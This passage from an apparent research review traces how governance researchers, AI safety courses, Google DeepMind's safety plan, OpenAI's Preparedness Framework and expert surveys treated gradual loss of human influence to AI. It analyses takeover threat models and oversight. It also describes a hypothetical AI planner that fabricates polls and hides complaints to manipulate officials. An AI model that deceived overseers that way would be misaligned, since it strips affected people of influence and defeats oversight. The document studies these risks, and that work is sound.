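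Dafoe warns that the perspectives are not mutually exclusive, but a reader could still easily conclude that alignment is for sudden failures by powerful agents and that structural analysis is for everything slower. His example is that thinking about general-purpose technologies could help people anticipate the politics and economics of a world in which superintelligence emerges. He gives no example of alignment research helping with the slow effects of many ordinary systems.

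Dafoe's 2020 essay then describes five pathways to existential catastrophe, or to conditions that make one more likely, which he thought the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives explained better:

- Better sensors, cyber weapons and autonomous weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence.
- Rapid shifts in power between countries could lead to war, and general turbulence could weaken people's ability to act together.
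- AI could increase inequality, displace labour and strengthen authoritarian governments, perhaps locking in bad values permanently.
- Polarisation and manipulation could leave democracies less able to deliberate, including about AI.
- Competition could erode human values.

Slow failure appears here as a social and political risk. In the pathway through inequality and authoritarianism, most people lose influence over their society, and in the one through manipulation, they might become less able to resist.

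Dafoe's argument about value erosion starts from the familiar worry that developers under pressure in an AI race will cut corners on safety. He generalises this to any value that has to be traded off against competitive performance, and suggests privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples. In the long run, competition could favour countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

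Competition threatens a value only when upholding it makes it harder to win. Carmakers, for example, can compete on safety if buyers will pay for it. Competition could come to threaten human involvement in decisions if AI systems made better and faster decisions without it.

Dafoe links value erosion to earlier work by Bostrom and Hanson, and to what Christiano called "greedy patterns". In the second part of his 2019 post, Christiano used this phrase for influence-seeking patterns, which he thought could arise in machine learning much as they do in competitive economies. So Dafoe knew the alignment literature and saw the same kind of selection in it, but he borrowed from the half of Christiano's post that is not about slow failure. He did not discuss the problem of measurable proxies or call value erosion an alignment failure.

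He also called it imperative that governance and technical research "be in conversation with each other". In his discussion of superintelligence, he wrote that progress on managing competition would make the safety problem easier, and that technical advances in verification could help countries coordinate. He later added that the other perspectives require even more collaboration between safety researchers, governance researchers and social scientists, and compared the community he wanted to a metropolis with dense connections to its surroundings.

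Dafoe therefore should not be read as reserving structural risk for governance researchers, but his invitation to technical researchers was vague. A safety researcher who wanted to make races less dangerous could start with verification, but the essay offers no comparable technical project for someone worried about value erosion.

### States that need their citizens

Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, proposed an economic mechanism for the political side of slow failure in *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021). He argued that industrialisation may have helped democracy spread and that automation could reverse the trend. If people's labour became less valuable, elites would have less reason to accept democracy, and greater demands for radical redistribution would strain it further. He thought dictatorship would more likely than not become the standard form of government again.

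In this account, ordinary citizens lose their influence without any AI system disobeying anyone. Unlike in Christiano's story, some people may remain firmly in charge, namely the dictators and their allies. Garfinkel was describing a political risk, which better alignment could make worse if the systems were aligned with a dictator.

In *AI Governance*, a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe used a similar mechanism to answer an objection to value erosion. The objection is that technology and competition have mostly made human life better over the long run, so there is little reason to expect them to make it worse now. Dafoe replied that life did not obviously improve after people took up farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on machines making workers more productive and on states needing educated and supportive citizens.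 AI could end that two-hundred-year trend if it replaced more labour than it complemented and reduced governments' need for public support.

Governance researchers had published much of the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment* three or four years before Kulveit and colleagues worked it out in far more detail.

The chapter also comes much closer than Dafoe's earlier texts to treating slow failure as misalignment in the broad sense. He still lists value erosion separately from "control, alignment, and political order", but he compares the problem of controlling AI with the old political problem of controlling companies, armies and parties. He writes that people have only patchwork solutions to the political problem, and that these sometimes fail catastrophically. As AI makes such organisations more powerful, he expects the two problems to "intertwine and compound".

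Dafoe uses the term "system misalignment" for a market that stops allocating resources well because of large externalities. He gives Enron, the energy company that used complex accounting to misrepresent its finances, as an example of a misaligned agent. He also mentions social media companies that optimised excessively for engagement and policymakers who focus too much on GDP. These are cases of getting what one measures, and he discusses them under a heading that includes the word "alignment".

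The chapter is strong evidence that governance work did treat slow failure as misalignment, but Dafoe never quite combines its points into one argument. He discusses misaligned markets and bad metrics in a section on AI as a technology of intelligence, and value erosion and the state's declining need for citizens much later, in a section on competition between great powers. A reader can combine these points into something like the 2025 account of gradual disempowerment.

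Dafoe also wrote that research on aligning and controlling AI was "almost exclusively being done by AI researchers", which was an informed impression rather than a count. Yet social scientists had long studied how one party can control another that knows more than it does. They had examined oversight, transparency, whistleblowers and representation, all of which might be useful for AI. Dafoe was asking social scientists to help with alignment, not asking alignment researchers to help with value erosion.

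He says that both his chapter and the wider literature focused mainly on catastrophic accidents. He analyzes races in much more depth than value erosion. He models a race as a contest in which two rivals keep raising the level of risk until one gives in. Under standard assumptions, each rival's expected loss is a third of the expected value of the prize. If a leader thinks winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, the model implies that the leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real races could be worse, since leaders may misjudge the risks or care too much about winning.

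Dafoe offers no such model of value erosion and asks for much more work on how it operates. He is unsure whether its slowness helps. People would have longer to notice the problem and coordinate, but they might never pay enough attention to act in time.

### GovAI's output from 2022 to 2026

GovAI left the University of Oxford and became a non-profit organisation in 2021, according to GovAI (2023). One way to sample its work since then is to sort all the summaries for 2022 to 2026 on its website's analysis page by main subject. There are 30 (GovAI 2026), including one that has no date but appears between two from early 2025. Some of the other dates are out of order and may be wrong, but this is unlikely to change the total.

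| Main subject | Number of summaries |
|---|---|
| Regulation of frontier models, company safety practices and access to models | 10 |
| International summits, institutions and policy abroad | 8 |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do | 2 |
| Compute, the processing power used to build AI | 2 |
| Biological risks | 2 |
| AI agents | 2 |
| Work and the use of AI in government | 2 |
| Public opinion and the "democratisation" of AI | 2 |
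| Incident reporting | 0 |
| Slow loss of human influence | 0 |

Someone else might sort a few of these differently. For example, a 2024 post on "automation evaluations" counts here as a post about work, but it also concerns evaluations. The count of zero for slow failure is less open to dispute. The nearest subjects are the effects of AI on jobs, the international sharing of its benefits, and a survey of 185 officials showing that most government workers use AI daily for routine tasks. That survey could help someone studying how governments come to rely on AI, but GovAI's summary is about what holds back wider adoption.

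Summaries of a sentence or two can miss things, and the choice of page can leave out relevant work. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one of the most relevant texts of the period, is not in the sample because it appeared on a forum. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, identifies one of its co-authors, Sam Clarke, as a GovAI researcher.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and worked mainly on company risk management, threats such as AI-enabled biological attacks, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation of frontier developers, and AI agents. None of these workstreams is named for a slow loss of human influence.

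One economics study estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of employees' tasks at US companies, or 47% if companies partly integrated the models into their software. An experiment with legal work found productivity gains of 34–140% on most tasks. Results like these could help researchers judge how soon workers might lose bargaining power, though higher productivity can also make workers more valuable, as Dafoe's account of industrialisation implies.

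Alan Chan and several co-authors proposed "agent infrastructure", technical systems outside an AI agent that shape how it deals with other people and systems. For instance, a protocol might tie each agent to an identifiable user. They argued that alignment alone could not reassure a business that some human would be held responsible if a user told an agent to break the law. Governance researchers were designing technical tools for interactions among many actors, the kind of work Critch had wanted from technical researchers. This makes the boundary between governance and technical research look less firm, though it doesn't directly address slow failure.

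Incident reporting is a sensible tool for other risks, but it may not suit slow failure. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026), both affiliated with GovAI and the policy research organisation RAND, studied nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, to see how governments might collect reports about AI. They define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it. In Christiano's story there may be no such event, because each decision to hand over more work can look like an improvement.

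The tool could still catch some symptoms. Wei and Heim describe how doctors, poison centres, farm workers and government agencies all report harm from pesticides, because no single group sees all of it. A similar network might detect many small cases in which people could not challenge an automated decision. Even with an accurate report on each case, somebody would have to recognise that together they added up to a loss of influence.

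GovAI has also considered much faster scenarios. Its home page features a piece on an intelligence explosion, which would compress years of progress into months. The page also features an index of how well workers in different occupations could adapt, so GovAI still covers the slower economic effects.

GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy, and both need answers about particular models and rules. These requests may have pushed slow failure off GovAI's agenda, but GovAI does not say that they did. Its researchers may instead have thought other risks more urgent, or may not have known how to make progress on slow failure.

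Counting publications may also be a poor way to judge a governance institute. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from trained people, credibility, connections and other things besides the research product. GovAI's fellowships had 74 participants in 2025, and a fellow could study slow failure without the result appearing in any list of GovAI posts, much as Clarke had done at the Future of Humanity Institute. The sample shows that slow failure was not a prominent subject in GovAI's public analysis, but it doesn't show that nobody there worked on it.

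### Kilian's framework

Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute and Florida Atlantic University, developed the structural idea further in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which he wrote in 2024 and revised in 2025. He uses complex systems research, which studies how interactions among many parts produce effects that are hard to predict from any one part.

Clarke had distinguished cases where social conditions make AI more dangerous from cases where AI makes other risks worse. Kilian makes a similar distinction and adds a category for feedback loops. Social conditions make AI more dangerous when a race leads a company to release an untested model, and AI makes society worse when social media algorithms polarise voters. In a feedback loop, social conditions and AI make each other worse, as when distrust between the United States and China leads to controls on computer chips, which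 encourage China to develop its own chips faster. Kilian traces all of this to trust, power and incentives, which he maps from individuals up to the whole world.

He lists slow failure among the especially concerning structural risks. In his account, businesses and governments have an incentive to use AI for complex decisions that people used to make, and they give up a little control each time. The systems' outputs then become new inputs, and the range of choices narrows. Part of this explanation is doubtful. He contrasts unpredictable human decisions with AI systems that are "inherently deterministic", but developers often add randomness to a model's outputs, and even a perfectly predictable system can recommend different things to different people. Researchers would have to measure whether AI narrows people's choices.

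Kilian does not treat this as misalignment. He gives misaligned objectives as an example of a more direct threat, although he considers structural forces "foundational" to how likely and severe such threats are. He says competition may lead a company to release a misaligned model, but he does not claim that a company or government could itself become misaligned as it relies more on AI.

His most useful addition is a proposed structural risk index, which would combine data on how quickly AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces integrate it, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people and organisations become. If demand for skilled workers fell while automation remained high, for example, the index would show a shift away from human labour. Researchers could then use the data in simulations where individuals, companies and states follow set rules, and run them many times to compare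 the effects of different policies.

This resembles the estimates of lost influence that Kulveit and colleagues called for, but it is still a design, with suggested data sources and no calculated scores. Dependence is also an imperfect measure of lost influence, because societies can depend on something, such as electricity, that doesn't make decisions for them. An index of slow failure would also need to record whether people can still overrule AI systems and how often they do.

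Kilian's policy proposals mostly address sudden failures. Apart from better foresight, he recommends kill switches, backup systems to stop one failure from spreading, and pauses for testing during development. These measures could help if an AI agent escaped or a market crashed, but they would do little about a gradual transfer of decisions in which the people in charge approved every step.

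## Uptake in courses, risk taxonomies and laboratory safety plans

Technical researchers came across the structural idea after 2019. A large introductory course on AI safety taught it, and Google DeepMind used it in its safety plan. This counts against the claim that mainly governance groups took up the idea. But technical researchers who used it mostly did so to describe work that someone else would have to do, which gives some support to the claim that no technical group was responsible for working on slow failure.

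### What newcomers to the field read

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online course about the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Effective Altruism Cambridge ran it, mainly for people with technical backgrounds. One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants, who met in small groups each week to discuss the readings.

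*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of the course, requires students to read the Lawfare essay in the eighth and last week, which introduces AI governance, alongside 14 pages of Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Christiano's *What failure looks like* comes in week 3 and Critch's post about the production web in week 4, both as descriptions of threats. Weeks 5 to 7 cover possible solutions. None of their required readings is mainly about groups of AI systems, though week 7 has a few optional ones that are. Students therefore encounter all the main ideas about slow failure, but the structural one comes as part of governance, after the technical solutions.

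Whoever adapted the list may have changed some of the readings, so the list does not prove that the original course assigned the essay. By late 2021 the core readings for the course's governance week included Dafoe's 2020 essay on the three perspectives, but not the Lawfare essay. The later *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which Richard Ngo compiled and the course used until 2023, doesn't list the Lawfare essay even as optional reading.

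Ngo kept *What failure looks like* as a core reading. He told students that its first part was about outer misalignment, which happens when developers reward a system for the wrong thing. The second part, he said, was about inner misalignment, which happens when a system learns the wrong goal even from a suitable reward. This describes Christiano's examples reasonably well, but it leaves out the competition that keeps people from correcting the rewards. A student who remembered only the label "outer misalignment" would think of slow failure as a problem with training. Critch's post, which might have corrected this impression, was now optional.

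The reading times in the curriculum roughly show its priorities. The core readings for weeks 1 to 7 take a little over 11 hours. Christiano's post takes 20 minutes of that, and the two governance readings take 50 minutes together. One is Dafoe's 2020 essay, and the other, by Jesse Clifton, uses game theory to study failures of cooperation involving advanced AI. Clifton's reading is fairly close to the technical work on bargaining and cooperation that Critch wanted, but Ngo presented it as another way of thinking about governance.

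The discussion questions were broader than the readings. One was how worried students were about "misuse vs structural vs accident risk", and another was how technical work could make governance easier or harder. In an earlier week, students considered what it would mean to align an AI system with a group of people, and whether companies and countries have goals the way a chess program does. Any of these could have led to a conversation about misaligned institutions. A curriculum can't show how many groups had that conversation or whether it changed anyone's research.

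After the readings, participants spent at least ten hours on a project of their own. Ngo suggested about a dozen, such as training a neural network, summarising a difficult paper or looking for alignment failures in a language model. None was about competition or the interaction of many AI systems. This gap is probably more important than the missing essay, because students who worried about a misaligned model had something to try that month, while the course offered only a discussion question to those who worried about structural risk.

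Students who wanted to learn more about governance could take a separate course. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, describes eight weeks of readings and a four-week project. The organisers have since removed the outdated reading list from the announcement, so it does not show whether governance students read the Lawfare essay. Separate courses made sense for teaching, but they also meant that a technical student who became interested in structural risk could move to the governance course.

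The three-part taxonomy reached people learning about governance. In *How could AI governance go wrong?*, a talk to Effective Altruism Cambridge in February 2022, the speaker answered the title's question with accidents, misuse and "structural or systemic risks". The speaker illustrated accidents with paper clips, misuse with some very bad men, and structural risks with a nuclear war. The choice of war was faithful to the original Lawfare essay, where it was also the main example. But someone who learned about structural risk from the talk's opening would have had little reason to connect it with a gradual loss of human influence.

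### Policy advice on alignment

Governance researchers did not always treat structural risk as their subject. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises governments, international organisations and philanthropic foundations on supporting alignment research. It recommends prioritising work that reduces accidents or misuse over work that mostly makes AI more useful. Companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it might achieve little or replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

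In a footnote, Guest and colleagues refer readers to Zwetsloot and Dafoe for a more complete taxonomy and exclude structural risk from the paper's scope. They give no reason in the footnote, but add that many of the problems and remedies the paper discusses could also apply to structural risk.

Part of the explanation may be that Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which AI systems act as their developers intended. Better alignment in this sense clearly helps if a system might otherwise pursue goals that nobody wants, or help a user build a weapon against the developer's wishes. It is less clear how it would help if every company's system did what the company intended and people still lost influence.

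However, their own argument about neglected work could support the opposite conclusion. A company can charge more for a chatbot that follows instructions, but it is hard to see which company would profit from preserving human influence across a whole economy. If public funders should pay for what companies neglect, technical work on slow failure seems a good candidate. A funder could reasonably object that it does not know what that work would involve.

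The paper nevertheless contains a structural argument, the "dangerous valley problem". A developer decides whether to release a system by weighing its own gains and losses, but other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. Alignment work could therefore make a system safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for society.

For example, suppose a company would gain $1 billion from releasing a system, its customers would gain another $1 billion, and an accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion. The company comes out ahead if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society as a whole comes out ahead only if it is below 2%. If the chance is 30%, the company doesn't release the system. If alignment researchers then reduce the chance to 10%, the company releases it, and society is worse off because it takes on an expected loss of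 $10 billion for a gain of $2 billion. If the researchers had reduced the chance to 1%, society as a whole would have gained from the release.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block such a release. Licensing changes the company's incentives instead of the system, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended in their 2019 essay. So the structural perspective influenced the paper's advice, or at least agrees with it, even though the paper does not discuss structural risk. The paper is still weak evidence that governance groups adopted the idea, because Guest and colleagues cite the essay mostly to say what they will not cover.

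Guest and colleagues also recommend a taxonomy by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, which does not use the word "structural". It divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. The first chapter of the Center for AI Safety's textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* follows the same division. Under AI races, the chapter covers competition between armies and between companies, as well as evolutionary pressures. Under rogue AI, it covers "proxy gaming", in which a system exploits an imperfect measure of what people want.

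This would split Christiano's account of slow failure in two, with the bad proxies under rogue AI and the competition that stops anyone from abandoning them under AI races. A student might learn both halves without seeing how they fit together. But the textbook also covers game theory, complex systems and international relations alongside the technical difficulties of building safe AI. The Center for AI Safety was training the same students in both technical and governance subjects, which is some evidence against a strict division between technical and governance researchers.

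### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 is the most detailed example here of an AI company using the idea of structural risk. In the plan, Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of response each calls for, rather than by subject, such as cyber-attacks or loss of control. They ask what drives each kind of harm, especially whether anyone involved is acting as an adversary.

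| Risk area | Main driver | What the plan does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Restricts access to dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Improves oversight and training, and adds monitoring in case they fail |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | Leaves them out of scope, but suggests standard safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar forces | Leaves them out of scope, but expects alignment techniques to help |

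The overview of these areas describes structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault. Two years earlier, in his exchange with Krueger, Shah had said "structural" sounded to him like this kind of claim about fault. Dafoe is one of the plan's 30 authors but not a listed core contributor. He was willing to put his name to a plan that set structural risk aside, but his authorship does not show that he chose its scope.

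The plan's summary defines structural risks by the test from the Lawfare essay, which is whether a change in one person or one system would have prevented the harm. In the body, Shah and colleagues instead define them as harms that no human or AI system intends and whose causes act over a long enough period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. This time condition separates structural risks from mistakes, which result from a short series of outputs.

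The two definitions cover different cases. A war that starts because AI makes both sides fear a first strike could be structural by the first definition, since neither side could have prevented it alone. It fits the second definition poorly if the crisis lasts a few days, although one might also count the years in which the armies acquired the technology. Slow failure fits the second definition very well because it is gradual and can happen without anyone wanting it.

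But having plenty of time in principle may not help much, given the obstacles to reversing course that Clarke described. Shah and colleagues also think AI could plausibly automate AI research and speed up progress so much that people would have very little calendar time to react to new problems. A loss of influence that would otherwise take decades might then take a few years. That loss might no longer count as structural by the second definition, but if every system did what its developer intended, it would not count as a mistake or misalignment either. The plan can consistently leave this case out because its four areas are not meant to be exhaustive, but a serious risk could arise there.

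Slow failure appears by description, though not by name, in a list of examples. Shah and colleagues write that AI systems may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, leading to a gradual loss of control for humanity. They cite Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper was then about two months old, along with Critch and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Other items in the list include:

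- AI companions that distract people from real relationships
- AI that does so much work that people lose their sense of achievement
- growing inequality, misinformation and more stable dictatorships
- the gradual fixing of everyone's values because they all ask the same AI assistant for moral advice
- the possibility that AI systems are conscious and deserve ethical treatment.

The plan notes that some of these may not amount to severe harm, and leaves ways of dealing with all of them to future work. This is good evidence that none of the people whose work the plan describes were responsible for slow failure. They knew about it, could cite the main papers and decided not to cover it. It is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind as a whole, since another team in the company may be studying a problem that the plan leaves out.

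### Reasons for leaving structural risks out

Shah and colleagues say that structural risks form a much bigger category than the others and that each may need its own approach. They also say that an AI developer is badly placed to address these risks, because solutions often require new norms or institutions. Deciding what counts as a solution may take broad political discussion, and a single technical fix is unlikely.

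The variety of structural risks is a good reason not to look for one solution to all of them, but it hardly justifies leaving out slow failure in particular. A team could study how people lose control of decisions without also studying AI companions or AI consciousness. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a way of analysing any risk, but the plan uses it as a category for risks that have little in common except that they do not fit elsewhere. This makes the category look harder to work on than some of the risks in it may be.

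The argument about what a developer can do is stronger, because Google DeepMind cannot make a government depend on its citizens' taxes or stop a rival's customers from automating their boards. People might also not want it to try, since a company that decided by itself how much influence everyone else should keep would be exercising a great deal of influence.

However, the plan's measures against misuse extend beyond the company. Under "societal readiness", Shah and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure. The equivalent for slow failure might be tools that help citizens challenge automated decisions or help officials check advice from AI. Such tools could help without solving the political problem, just as patching software helps against crime without ending it.

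Some of the plan's general limits also tend to exclude slow failure, although Shah and colleagues do not give them as reasons for excluding structural risks. They define severe harms as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and slow failure may never produce a recognisable incident. They also want methods that a company could quickly add to its current training process, because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. For similar reasons, they postpone work on other difficult problems, including goal drift (a change in an AI system's goals over time) and new risks from superintelligence.

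The plan's treatment of misalignment may be a further reason. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the model, so researchers can in principle detect it by examining the model. To detect misuse, mistakes and structural risks, researchers would also have to examine how people use the model. Shah and colleagues' ideal for dealing with misalignment is "informed oversight". If an overseer knows everything the AI system knew when it produced an output, and correctly endorses the output, then the output was not misaligned.

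This ideal would not prevent the gradual loss of control that Critch described, in which company boards stop checking their AI executives so that they can keep up with other firms. An overseer with complete information might agree with each board's decision, given what its competitors were doing. The problem arises because all the boards make the same decision, and nobody would find it by examining one model. A team that studies models may naturally treat such a problem as outside its job, however important the team thinks it is.

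### Parts of slow failure that the plan does cover

The first part of Christiano's story depends on AI systems that pursue measurable proxies. Shah and colleagues list a similar problem, "specification gaming", as one of their two sources of misalignment. It occurs when developers give a system a reward or training data that does not match what they want. Much of the plan's oversight work is meant to prevent this.

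One of their examples resembles slow failure on a small scale. An AI system helping to plan a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners, invents polls that show public support and hides the complaints. Shah and colleagues say the system disempowers people through deception and manipulation, and they count this as misalignment.

Suppose instead that planners in fifty cities use an honest planning tool. It shows them every complaint, but its proposals are usually good and take months to check, so the planners check less each year. Residents may end up with as little influence as in the first case. This would be a structural risk, because nobody has deceived the planners and the tool has done what its developer intended. The plan's methods would help with the dishonest system but not with the planners' habit of approving whatever the honest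 one suggests.

Shah and colleagues argue that their work could still help with structural risks, because if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments will be able to impose requirements that are hard to state exactly. For instance, a regulator might require AI advisers to leave important decisions to officials. Nobody could list every important decision in advance, but a well-trained model could apply the rule sensibly in most cases.

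Alignment research could plausibly help with slow failure in this way, if a regulator wants such a rule and can enforce it. But companies and governments could use the same techniques to make delegation more attractive, as in the example of the ten firms. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whether the rules are in place before people come to rely on the systems.

The plan also relies on delegation, since AI would help people supervise the most capable systems. Shah and colleagues expect that if progress speeds up, AI may also have to take on more of the safety work. This may well be necessary, and it is meant to keep AI systems doing what people want, but people would still be handing over work because they cannot keep pace, which is how slow failure proceeds in Christiano's story. A safety team would therefore have its own reasons to measure how much its members still understood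 and could overrule.

Shah and colleagues also discuss competition in several places outside their pages on structural risk. They call technical solutions only half of the picture, and want companies to agree on safety standards so that competitive pressure does not start a race to the bottom. When they discuss mistakes, they single out military uses of AI, where competition could lead armed forces to deploy systems despite the risks. Here they use the structural perspective as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended, to explain why an ordinary accident might happen.

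Shah and colleagues also describe a method that researchers could use to study structural risks directly. With tools such as Concordia, researchers can fill a simulated world with AI agents that have a basic understanding of social life, then run the simulation many times under different conditions to see how markets behave, how cooperation develops or whether a policy works. The paper discusses this among the benefits of advanced AI for the social sciences, without linking it to the gradual loss of control it describes later. Simulated agents may behave quite differently from real companies and voters, so the results would need careful checking. Still, technical researchers cannot have left slow failure alone only because no experiment was conceivable.

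### Capability thresholds

AI companies also have frameworks for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. Shah and colleagues explain that researchers at Google DeepMind first work out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. They then set a threshold, the level of capability at which that harm would become much easier to cause, and test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. They might ask it questions about making a pathogen, since they can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon. When a model gets close to the threshold, the company prepares tighter security and restricts access. Shah and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's 2023 policy as other examples of work on such thresholds.

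Slow failure is hard to express as a threshold of this kind. A company could test whether a model can run a firm's purchasing department without a manager, but it would probably see a high score as good news about its product. How much influence people lose depends less on whether one model can do the job than on how many firms use it, whether managers can still overrule it and what happens to those who refuse. A company could learn some of this by studying its customers, but very little from tests before release.

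OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of that version, gives the rule for choosing these areas. A capability has priority if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

The last condition can cover slow harms, because a harm need only be instantaneous or irremediable, not both. A permanent loss of human influence would be irremediable, however long it took, but it would become so only near the end. Safeguards would do the most good earlier, while people could still reverse the loss, and at that stage it would not meet the condition. OpenAI could deal with this by judging the final outcome instead of the early stages, and its stated aim of preparing in advance suggests that it should.

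The other conditions are harder for slow failure to meet. There is no agreed measure of lost influence, so slow failure would be hard to classify as measurable. It may not count as net new either, since bureaucracies and markets weakened people's control over decisions long before AI. A critic could say the rule favours risks that are easy to test over those that matter most. OpenAI could fairly answer that a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure.

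The framework was still in use in August 2026. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, it described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The framework's continued use doesn't settle whether the 2025 rule still applies with the same wording, so it is safest to treat "instantaneous or irremediable" as OpenAI's position in 2025.

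OpenAI had good reasons to concentrate on sudden harm that summer. It had the evidence about Astra, and it was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said both had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. A gradual loss of human influence is unlikely to put a company under the same pressure, because there may never be a particular time when the company has to respond.

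## Surveys of researchers and counts of their output

In 2020, researchers in AI safety and governance thought slow failure was about as likely as the better-known scenario of a single superintelligent system taking over. It is much harder to say how many of them worked on slow failure, because the main counts of papers and staff weren't designed to identify that kind of work.

### Belief in 2020

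The most direct evidence about researchers' beliefs comes from a survey that Clarke, apc and Schuett ran in August 2020. They invited 135 prominent safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses, a rate of 56% (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The options were a takeover by one hostile superintelligence, the scenarios in each of the two parts of Christiano's 2019 post, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

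The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Christiano's slow scenario therefore had about the same median as the superintelligence scenario. Clarke and his colleagues pointed out that researchers had examined the superintelligence scenario far more closely, and concluded that people should work out the less familiar scenarios in more detail.

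Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the options. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

These probabilities assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how worried respondents were overall. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full version of the survey, gives a median of about 10% for the chance of any AI catastrophe. Multiplying this by the figure for the slow scenario gives roughly 1%. This estimate is crude, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products, and individual estimates of the overall risk ranged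 from 0.1% to 100%. Still, it suggests that a typical respondent considered slow failure a serious possibility but did not expect it.

The blog post is also the only available source on whether governance and technical researchers answered differently. People in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, and people in technical fields were slightly more worried about failures to make AI systems pursue the right thing. The blogger estimated the difference at something like 10% against 15%, from graphs that were hard to read. Christiano's slow scenario presumably belongs with the technical failures. If so, technical researchers thought it at least as likely as governance researchers did, which is weak evidence against the idea that only governance people believed in it.

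The wording of the slow option matters too. Clarke and his colleagues described AI systems that pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, so that humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future", which is a fairly weak condition. But respondents had to exclude any case in which the superintelligence scenario or Christiano's second, sudden scenario also occurred. A respondent who expected decades of gradual loss followed by a breakdown would have had to put that probability elsewhere.

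The option also assumes that slow failure involves misalignment. A world in which AI systems follow instructions and competition causes the damage fit only under "other". Critch had not yet published his story about the production web, but Dafoe's 2018 agenda had described value erosion two years earlier. The survey's description of war refers readers to that agenda, but value erosion is not among the options. Some of the 20% for "other scenarios" could have been for failures of this kind. Respondents described some of the "other" scenarios in comments, and most had no public write-up, but the published summary does not list them.

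In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap and said readers should treat the results only as signposts to what people found plausible. That caution seems right. The survey is also six years old, and predates ChatGPT, most companies' safety frameworks and the phrase "gradual disempowerment".

### Later surveys

No later survey seems to ask researchers to compare slow failure with sudden takeover. The larger surveys usually combine the two. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but these estimates don't separate the risk of slow failure from that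 of sudden takeover.

Other questions assume the danger comes from a system with its own drives. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated statements such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The boards in Critch's story could agree with both statements and still lose control, so agreement doesn't necessarily indicate optimism. In the same survey, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but this figure doesn't show which catastrophes they had in mind.

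A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closer. It gathered the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Each expert chose the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. Power centralisation overlaps with slow failure, though power centralised by a dictator or a company could leave some people firmly in control.

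"Overreliance and unsafe use" is closer to how slow failure would begin. It came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth of 24 for severity. One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Another is that overreliance looks common, but mild in any single case. The five-year horizon probably also matters. An expert could, without contradiction, believe that growing dependence will eventually lead people to lose control of their society and still leave it off a list of worries for 2030.

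### Eighty papers from three companies

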